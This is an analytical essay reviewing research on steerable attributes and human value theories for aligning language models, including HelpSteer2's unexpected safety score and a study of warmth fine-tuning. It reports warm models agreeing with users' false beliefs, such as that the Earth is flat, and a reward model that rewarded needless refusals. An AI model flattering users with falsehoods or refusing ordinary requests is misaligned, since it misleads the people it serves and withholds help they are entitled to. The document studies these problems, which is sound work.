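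One of the questions is how much hitmen cost. A response that warns about the law and offers help has +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A response that lists prices has +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security. If a developer sets the target to +1 for conformity, security and benevolence and 0 for the rest, the warning matches it exactly. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the price list is 6 points away, because it differs by 2 each on conformity and security and by 1 each on benevolence and achievement. Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for reducing this distance.

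The labels separated safe from unsafe responses fairly well. Safe ones mostly supported security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and unsafe ones mostly opposed them. But a human value can change its meaning when researchers apply it to a model. For Schwartz, achievement is a person's success in the eyes of others. In the hitman example, the achievement label seems to mean only that the model did what the user asked, which is close to what HelpSteer calls helpfulness.

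Kang and colleagues wanted models to answer as people with a given profile would. They used survey data from 54,763 people in 28 European countries to form 100 groups with similar values, and added the average profile of each country. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-7B for each of the 128 profiles.

The model was trained on arguments labeled with the values they express. If a group scored at least 3 on every value in an argument, the model learned to output that it would make the argument, and otherwise that it would not. It also learned to rate how much it identified with an argument, on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the mean squared error on three tests (lower is better), with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

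| Model | Values questionnaire | Everyday behavior | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, profile in the prompt | 0.189 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, profile in the prompt | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the profile | **0.034** | **0.071** | **0.099** |

Fine-tuning helped most with the questionnaire, whose format closely resembled the training. It made almost no difference on the everyday behavior test, in which the model said whether it would act like the person in a short scenario. An error of 0.071 means the model was typically off by about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing the middle would give an error of 0.083 if the true scores were spread evenly over the scale. The behavior test also compared the model's answers with the group's value scores, not with anything its members had done.

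The opinion test is better evidence, because it compares the model with the group's real survey answers on politics, trust and well-being. Fine-tuning reduced the error on this test by more than a quarter, which suggests that ten numbers carry some information about what people think on other subjects. The HelpSteer settings were never meant to carry such information. However, a model that predicts what a group believes isn't necessarily a better assistant for its members.

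### Choosing the values that matter for a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used individual profiles. They surveyed 959 people in the United States on the 19 values of the refined theory and picked 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. For each question, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this rating by the value's importance to the user, measured relative to that user's average, and selects the two values with the highest products.

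The table applies this to the question about the job abroad, with the European group's profile and invented relevance ratings.

| Value | Importance compared with average | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +1.37 | 0.5 | **+0.69** |
| Stimulation | +0.57 | 1 | **+0.57** |
| Security | +0.27 | 1 | +0.27 |
| Benevolence | −0.73 | 0.5 | −0.37 |
| Self-direction | −0.73 | 1 | −0.73 |

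The model would receive tradition and stimulation as the values to follow, along with a note to give less weight to self-direction and benevolence. Tradition and stimulation happen to be on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The method has found what matters to these people, but the model still has to decide whether the home town or the adventure comes first. (An individual's profile may be less contradictory than this one, since a group's average can combine people who love tradition with people who love novelty.)

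To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict and either side is defensible. They compared several ways of steering and measured how well the values in an answer matched the user's profile. Naming the two selected values in the prompt worked better than giving the model the user's whole profile or the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Combining the prompt with a small add-on for each value, trained with DPO, worked best.

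SteerLM puts every attribute value in front of every response, which is reasonable for five attributes that nearly always apply. With 19 psychological values, most are irrelevant to any one question, and the result for whole profiles suggests that the irrelevant ones distract the model.

Users with different priorities didn't benefit equally. Models were hardest to steer towards self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement. Ordinary safety training may be responsible, because it teaches models to be considerate, and advice that puts the user's status first may go against that training. If so, a user's value settings would conflict with settings the developer has already chosen.

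Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they want answers to reflect the user's priorities, not to predict or agree with the user's decisions. Their test fits that aim, but it doesn't show whether people would find the advice more useful. An answer can match someone's values perfectly and still be bad advice.

Kim and colleagues asked models to express a value at a particular strength, so that a request for +5 should produce text that scores about +5. They tested ten models on Schwartz's values, moral foundations, rights and duties. The models responded asymmetrically to the requested strength, and when several values were requested together, a strong one tended to dominate the others. A user therefore could not assume that equal changes to two settings would have equal effects. Value profiles of different religious groups still helped the model Phi-4 predict those groups' survey answers, raising its accuracy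 from 44.5% to 57.4%.

### Deriving value dimensions from what models write

Schwartz started from human needs, and a language model doesn't obviously share them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, started from text that models had written. They used language models to find statements that express a value, to name each value and to remove near-duplicates. They then scored 33 models on the remaining values, testing each model under 21 prompts that encouraged different values, which gave 693 test subjects. Finally, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to group values whose scores rose and fell together.

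This produced five dimensions:

- social responsibility, which includes equity, empathy and teamwork
- risk-taking, which includes boldness and adventure
- rule-following, which includes order and prudence
- self-competence, which includes confidence and achievement
- rationality, which includes objectivity and logic

Some of this resembles Schwartz's theory. Risk-taking conflicts with rule-following, much as stimulation conflicts with conformity, and the five dimensions form a circle, as Schwartz's values do. Rationality has no clear counterpart among his ten values. It is probably closest to HelpSteer's correctness, though a logical answer can still be factually wrong.

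The researchers compared their dimensions with Schwartz's ten values and with his four broader groups. CFI and RMSEA measure how well each system explains the way the models' values vary together.

| Test | Schwartz, four groups | Schwartz, ten values | Five new dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.23 | **0.68** |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | **0.10** | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Predicting which of two models is safer | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | **87% ± 9** |
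| Harmlessness after training | Not tested | −1.40 | **−1.26** |
| Helpfulness after training | Not tested | 2.13 | **2.16** |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their system is superior, but the evidence is mixed. All three systems fall below the CFI of 0.90 that psychologists usually look for, so none describes the models well, and the new one is slightly worse on RMSEA. The comparison also favored the new system, because the researchers built its five dimensions from half of the measurements and tested them on the other half, while they had to fit Schwartz's categories to a vocabulary chosen for the new system. The margins of error overlap for predicting safety, and the gain in predicting helpfulness is tiny.

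For the last two tests, Ye and colleagues used pairs of preferred and rejected answers to calculate one target score per value, then trained a model towards those scores. Everyone gets the same targets, so the method has the same drawback as a single reward, however good the dimensions are. They acknowledge this limitation.

### The values in Claude's conversations

Researchers can also look at which values come up when people use a model. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 (44%) in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts. Value settings would have had little effect on the other 56%.

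The researchers counted any consideration about what is good or desirable as a value if it seemed to guide one of Claude's answers. For users, they counted only values that people stated outright. Claude itself extracted the values, and human reviewers accepted 98.8% of those they checked. The researchers found 3,307 values in Claude's answers.

The table gives the share of conversations in which some of the most common values appeared.

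| Value | In Claude's answers | Stated by users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Not in the top ten |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Not in the top ten |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Directness | Not in the top ten | 1.5% |

The values in Claude's answers look much more like HelpSteer's list than Schwartz's. Clarity is close to HelpSteer's coherence, and thoroughness is part of its correctness. Practical values and values about knowledge, such as accuracy, made up more than half of the values in Claude's answers. Few of the human value theories the researchers examined include values about knowledge.

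The broad definition partly explains the result. Schwartz would probably not call thoroughness a basic value, since hardly anyone has it as a goal in life. Anthropic also trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the list partly reflects what one developer wanted. The users' column is more independent evidence, and efficiency, clarity and directness are prominent there too. But people asking for help with a cover letter have little reason to mention that they care about tradition.

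Huang and colleagues also found that each of Schwartz's values seemed to have a counterpart among the 3,307. Which of the 3,307 appeared depended on the task. Healthy boundaries came up disproportionately often in relationship advice, and historical accuracy in questions about controversial events. A fixed profile can't capture this variation by itself, which supports selecting the relevant values for each question.

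### Should developers use a theory of human values?

The best argument for using a psychological value theory is that some people want different answers for reasons that HelpSteer's attributes don't cover. In the example of the job abroad, the user's priorities are most of what the model needs to know, and adjusting verbosity would shorten the advice without making it fit those priorities. A user could write "I care more about security than adventure" in the prompt, but would have to think of it each time. A questionnaire that researchers have tested in dozens of countries collects the same information once, and the results apply to questions that neither the user nor the developer foresaw. Developers can also use the circle to predict which combinations will conflict, whereas the developers of practical attributes had to discover conflicts by experiment.

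A common objection is that a theory based on human needs can't describe a model, because a model has no needs. This is a good reason to doubt that "hedonism" or "achievement" describes much of a model's own behavior, and the strange use of achievement in *Value FULCRA* adds to that doubt. The objection is much weaker against Poole and Jahanbakhsh, because their profiles describe the user. Their model has to represent what security means to a person, which doesn't require it to want security itself.

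User profiles have other problems. Schwartz notes that people adapt their values to their circumstances, and that those in economic hardship value security and power more. Someone who fills in the questionnaire during a year of unemployment might later get overcautious advice about a good job offer. A profile is also far more personal than a verbosity setting. Kang and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained a person's value scores could use them to make a model imitate that person without consent.

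For most requests, the practical attributes are the better settings because they apply to nearly everything and users can see whether the model has followed them. Value profiles could be a useful addition that the model applies only to personal advice. A developer would still have to decide how far to follow them, because Schwartz's theory describes what people find important without calling any value good or bad. If a user who cares most about power asks how to deal with a rival at work, a developer could use the theory to identify advice that suits the user, but the theory gives no reason to consider the rival's interests.

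## What moral content do these attribute sets leave out?

When a landlord asks a language model to write to his tenant, only the landlord can choose the settings. HelpSteer's attributes describe how useful, accurate, clear, technical and long the message is, but not how it treats the tenant. The other attribute sets have similar gaps, with a few exceptions.

### Five moral concerns

The table compares the sets on harm to others, fairness between people, honesty, privacy and respect for the user's own choices. Morality includes more than these five concerns, but few people would call any of them unimportant.

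| Attribute set | Harm to others | Fairness | Honesty | Privacy | User's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Toxicity, violence, inappropriateness | None (hate speech label dropped) | Accuracy only, as part of quality | None (personal information label dropped) | None |
| HelpSteer | None | None | Accuracy only, as part of correctness | None | None |
| UltraFeedback | None | None | Honesty and truthfulness | None | None |
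| Rewards-in-Context | Harmlessness | None | Faithfulness, in summaries only | None | None |
| Directional Preference Alignment | None | None | Honesty and truthfulness, averaged into helpfulness | None | None |

SteerLM's toxicity and violence labels describe the text itself rather than the harm it can do. A polite guide to stealing a grandmother's savings would probably score 0 on both. The harmlessness attribute in Rewards-in-Context is broader, but its reward model also gave high scores to needless refusals.

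UltraFeedback's honesty rating concerns whether a model admits what it doesn't know. A model can do this while helping its user deceive someone else. Directional Preference Alignment uses the honesty ratings but averages them with three others, so a user can't ask for more honesty without also asking for more of the rest.

HelpSteer's correctness attribute partly overlaps with honesty. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, raters were to prefer a response that declined to answer for lack of internet access over one that made up facts. They could also tick a box if a response failed to address a false premise in the prompt. Both rules reward candor, though the published attribute is called only correctness.

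To protect the privacy of people mentioned in the data, Wang and colleagues told raters to skip any task that contained names, addresses, phone numbers or similar details. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that raters hardly ever compared a response that handled someone's private details carefully with one that didn't, so a reward model trained on their ratings can't learn much about privacy.

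None of the sets has a separate attribute for respecting the user's choices. Helpfulness comes closest, since HelpSteer's top rating requires a response that fits the spirit of the request. But a response can do exactly what the user asked and still push them towards one option. For example, a model asked for the advantages and disadvantages of an operation might give an accurate list but arrange it to make refusing the operation look foolish.

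### Two replies for a landlord

In an invented example, a landlord asks for a short message telling his tenant that her rent will go up by $150 in March and asking her to confirm by Friday. He adds that she is a single mother who dreads moving her son to another school.

One reply reads: "Your rent will be $150 higher from March. I know how hard it would be for your son to change schools, so please confirm by Friday that you're staying." The other reads: "Your rent will be $150 higher from March. Please let me know by Friday whether you're staying, and call me first if you'd like to talk about it."

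A HelpSteer rater could reasonably give both replies a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and a 1 for complexity and verbosity. Both include everything the landlord asked for, and neither contains a false statement. But the first uses the mother's fear for her son to pressure her, while the second leaves the decision to her. If the ratings are the same, training on them would not teach a model to prefer the second reply.

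The other attribute sets wouldn't reliably distinguish the replies either. Neither reply is toxic, violent or falsely confident. The harmlessness model in Rewards-in-Context might score the second higher, but such models are usually tested on requests for false documents and help with similar crimes, and the pressure in the first reply is mild by comparison.

Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response with a verbosity of 0 gives no information beyond what the user requested. An unrequested note telling the landlord that local law may require longer notice would therefore raise the verbosity rating. A landlord who sets verbosity to 0 is less likely to see that note, and the tenant is more likely to get an unlawful demand.

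Raters may score the two replies differently. One might give the first a lower helpfulness score because it seems manipulative, while another might give it a higher score because it is more likely to work. Either way, the helpfulness data would include an opinion about how to treat the tenant.

### A safety score without a safety attribute

There is good evidence that moral judgments can enter a dataset this way. In the original HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues call helpfulness and safety "twin prime objectives" but set out to define only helpfulness. HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute either, yet a reward model trained on it did very well on the safety part of RewardBench. That part tests whether a reward model gives a refusal the higher score when the user makes an unsafe request.

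Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B model on four datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each version scored the better response higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | **92.8** | 90.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
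| HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | **56.8** | 54.9 |

The version trained on HelpSteer2 even beat the one trained on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected partly to make models harmless. So a model can learn something about safety from the ratings even if the attribute set omits it. This doesn't always happen, since the version trained on the original HelpSteer was only slightly better than chance.

Wang and colleagues hadn't expected the high safety score. They suggest that helpful responses may tend to be safe, but they don't test this. Several other differences between the datasets could have contributed.

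### Did the scoring formula favor refusals?

RewardBench needs one score per response, so the researchers combined the five predicted ratings with the weights NVIDIA recommends for this reward model (0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity). They searched for the best weights but don't say whether the HelpSteer version used the same ones, so a difference in weights could explain part of the gap between 56.8 and 92.8.

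The negative weight on verbosity could favor refusals because they are often short. Suppose a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbor's front door. The ratings below are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6.05 |
| Refusal, if raters find it useless | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.80 |
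| Refusal, if raters find it appropriate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6.70 |

The refusal gains 1.2 points for being shorter but loses 0.55 for its simpler language, which leaves an advantage of 0.65. Rating it one point lower on both helpfulness and correctness reduces its score by 1.45. The refusal therefore scores higher than the instructions only if its ratings for those two attributes are within about half a point of theirs. If raters consider refusals unhelpful, the advantage from length is too small to make up the difference.

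A later result makes brevity an even less likely explanation. The reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that learned only from helpfulness ratings had an average accuracy of 93.0% over the four categories, with 84.2% on difficult chat. Even if it got every chat and reasoning pair right, its safety accuracy must have been at least

4 × 93.0 − 84.2 − 100 − 100 = 87.8%

This model had no verbosity score to subtract, and it apparently needed only helpfulness ratings to score high on safety. However, it was a different model from the one in the table, so other changes may have helped.

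### Where the moral judgments could have come from

HelpSteer2's raters also judged safety, which isn't one of the five published attributes. They marked each response as a pass or a fail. A response failed if it contained hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, violence, profanity or stereotypes, or if it promoted illegal or harmful acts. The guidelines for the original HelpSteer listed only the five attributes.

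This extra rating could have influenced the others, because someone who has to decide whether a response is safe will probably keep safety in mind when deciding how helpful it is. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and the response blames the condition on a tainted body and soul. The response fails on safety and gets a 1 for helpfulness and a 0 for correctness. But it is also bad medical advice, so the low ratings don't show how raters would treat a response that was accurate, useful and dangerous.

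Wang and colleagues don't report whether they removed the responses that failed. If they kept those responses, the reward model could have learned directly that harmful responses get low helpfulness ratings. Otherwise, it would have had fewer harmful responses to learn from, and the high score would be more surprising.

The prompts also changed between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer's office-style prompts seldom gave a model anything to refuse, while over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their conversations with ChatGPT. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) also used ShareGPT conversations and sorted them into six types, one of which was refusals. HelpSteer2 probably includes some requests that ChatGPT refused, though it doesn't include ChatGPT's replies.

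Most of the new responses came from models that NVIDIA had trained with RLHF and similar methods, and models trained this way often refuse harmful requests. In the longer conversations, a reward model trained on HH-RLHF also helped choose the assistant's earlier turns, partly to make them safe. Raters judged only the final turn, but they read it after earlier turns in which the assistant was well-behaved.

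The improvement may also not be specific to safety. From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, accuracy rose by 36.0 percentage points on safety and by 35.8 on reasoning. The HelpSteer version may have been poor at anything unlike the office tasks it had learned from, in which case more varied prompts and more careful ratings would have helped in both categories.

Most likely, HelpSteer2 contained enough requests that called for a refusal, and raters gave good refusals high marks for helpfulness. A direct test would compare the helpfulness ratings of refusals in the dataset with those of responses that did what the user asked.

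RewardBench's safety test covers whether to help with a dangerous request. Almost nobody thinks that a model should refuse to write the landlord's message, so even a perfect safety score would be little evidence of how considerately the model would treat other people when it helps with an ordinary request like that one.

### Whose idea of helpfulness?

If raters' moral judgments enter through helpfulness, it matters that all of the raters for HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 lived in the United States.

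Suppose a woman asks how to tell her parents that she has been offered a job in another city. One response helps her announce that she is taking it, and another helps her ask for their opinion before she decides. The definition of a 4 for helpfulness refers to the spirit of the request, so the rater has to guess what she wants from the conversation. A rater who thinks adults should choose their own careers may consider the first response more helpful, while one who thinks of a move as a family decision may prefer the second. Americans disagree about this, and the balance of opinion could be different elsewhere.

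A small difference in such ratings can have a large effect. A response that loses one point each on helpfulness and correctness loses 1.45 points in the formula for RewardBench, nearly as much as the 1.6-point difference between the lowest and highest verbosity. Raters' scores for helpfulness and correctness are closely correlated, so a rater's disapproval could easily lower both.

The safety rating also depended on local standards. A response failed if it contained any curse word, which would seem strict to many people outside formal settings. It also failed if it promoted illegal activities, but laws vary by place, for example on whether a landlord can raise the rent with a few weeks' notice, and American raters presumably had American law in mind.

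Wang and colleagues think this problem is limited because the attributes are mostly objective, though they accept that the dataset may be less useful for people outside the United States. Their reasoning is plausible for verbosity and for correctness on factual questions, but much less so for helpfulness in personal advice. Nobody has published ratings of the same responses by people in other countries, so the size of the effect is unknown.

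A user who disagrees with the raters can't use the settings to correct for any of this. Lowering helpfulness would remove the unwanted moral judgment, but it would also make the answers worse in every other way.

### Should moral limits be adjustable?

A natural reply is that attribute sets should leave out moral concerns, because users should control the style of an answer while the developer sets the moral limits for everyone. On this view, there should be no fairness setting because no user should be able to turn fairness down. Dong and colleagues used similar reasoning when they dropped the label for hate speech.

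The case of the landlord's tenant is a good argument for this position. A user who chooses long answers has to read them, but when a landlord chooses how much consideration to show a tenant, the tenant bears the consequences. The tenant has no say in the setting and can't agree to it without knowing about it.

SteerLM follows this principle only in part. Dong and colleagues set some limits themselves by leaving out labels, but in their ethics statement they favor letting developers control the rest, including toxicity and violence. Developers could then restrict users' access.

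A good reason to let developers decide is that a studio that writes dialogue for a violent game needs different limits from a company that tutors children. Turning up toxicity to write a game villain's insults seems harmless, because they don't hurt a real person.

But the same setting would work just as well for writing insulting messages to a real tenant. Checking users before giving them access can establish why they want the setting, but not what each message is for. The danger from the original model was probably modest, since its answers scored low for toxicity on average even at the highest setting. Access rules would matter more for a model that followed the setting more faithfully.

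Fixing the moral limits also doesn't solve the landlord's case, because a rule against threats or illegal evictions wouldn't stop the model from mentioning the son's school. Treating people considerately is a matter of degree, which ratings capture well. A developer could have people rate how well a response treats anyone outside the conversation, train on the ratings, and fix the setting at its maximum, much as SteerLM sets correctness to its maximum by default.

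Raters might agree on such an attribute no better than they do on coherence, and fixing it at its maximum would impose their idea of consideration on everyone. A landlord who needs to be firm with a tenant who hasn't paid for six months might get a message too gentle to be useful. These problems are guesses, since none of the five projects tried such a setting.

Models' answers to some moral questions should probably stay adjustable. People rank Schwartz's values differently, and someone who puts security above adventure isn't making a mistake that a developer ought to correct. If a user asks whether to leave a safe job, the choice mainly affects the user's own life, so the answer should reflect the user's priorities. A reasonable division would let users decide how the model weighs their own interests without letting them decide how little weight it gives to other people's.

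### How companies divide the two

Companies already separate adjustable style from fixed limits to some extent. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues recommend that developers protect against malicious use with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for moderating and monitoring a model. The protection is then separate from the attribute settings, so a user who changes verbosity doesn't affect it.

OpenAI promises that ChatGPT's style settings, such as warmth, don't change its capabilities. Companies also want their models to be warm by default. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI aims to make models "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users. They cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, and an article by Anthropic.

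Dividing settings in this way is safe only if changing the style doesn't change the moral content. If a friendlier tone makes a model less honest, a setting labeled "warmth" also affects honesty.

### Warmth and honesty

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from ShareGPT conversations in a warmer style, with expressions of empathy, informal language and phrases that validated the user's feelings. They instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewrites, and human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer than the originals.

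The researchers compared the original and warm models on questions with clear answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. In some versions, the user also mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In others, the user said they believed a wrong answer.

In the paper's illustration, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

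| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, so an extra 7.4 points is a large increase. On average, it raised the error rate by about 60%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. This presumably comes from the more difficult conditions, because the average increase on the plain questions was at most 8.6 points for any of the four tasks.)

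Compared with the original models, the warm models lost the most accuracy when users were sad. That is a problem of fairness as well as honesty, because people who are struggling may be more likely to want a warm model and less able to check its answers.

### Is warmth itself to blame?

The researchers checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to the new style. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their responses averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length reduced the difference in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

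The most informative check trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Changing a model's style therefore doesn't always make it less accurate.

The published version of this check tested three models and found statistically significant differences between warm and cold in 79% of conditions. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested only two of those models and reported about 90%. The title also changed from "makes them less reliable" to the more cautious "can reduce accuracy".

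The researchers compared a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so they could have missed cases where GPT-4o softened a correction. A model trained on those responses would learn to soften corrections too. The cold rewriting went through the same process, but a direct style gives less reason to soften anything. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

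They suggest that human writing is part of the reason. People often avoid contradicting a friend who is upset, so warm writing tends not to contain corrections. A model trained to sound warm may also learn not to correct people. Raters could strengthen the link if they reward kind answers over correct ones.

### What this means for style settings

The study didn't test ChatGPT's warmth setting. The closest comparison is an experiment that asked unmodified models for warmth in the system prompt. The increase in errors was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, but it still reached 12 points for Llama-70b and 14 for Qwen-32b when the user stated a false belief. How OpenAI implements its setting could make a large difference.

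Even if OpenAI's promise of the same capabilities is true, it may not be enough to make a warmth setting safe. The warm models in the study kept nearly all of their scores on standard tests but agreed with more false beliefs. To check safety, a developer would have to test the setting with users who are emotional, mistaken or both.

Length may have a similar but weaker effect. Across the study, each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. Turning down HelpSteer's verbosity setting shortened the average answer by about 700 characters. If the same relationship held, that would correspond to about 2 more errors per 100 questions. This is a rough extrapolation between very different models and tasks, and the correlation doesn't show that brevity causes errors.

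These results weaken the proposal to fix moral limits and leave style to the user, but they don't refute it. A developer could still offer a warmth setting and limit it to levels at which the model remains honest. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose training that rewards warmth and accuracy together, or that uses examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses.

SteerLM's approach would be one way to try this. If people rated warmth and correctness separately, the data could include warm answers that correct the user and warm answers that don't, with different correctness ratings. But none of the five attribute sets includes warmth, so a developer would have to collect warmth ratings before testing whether a model can follow both labels when a sad user is wrong.
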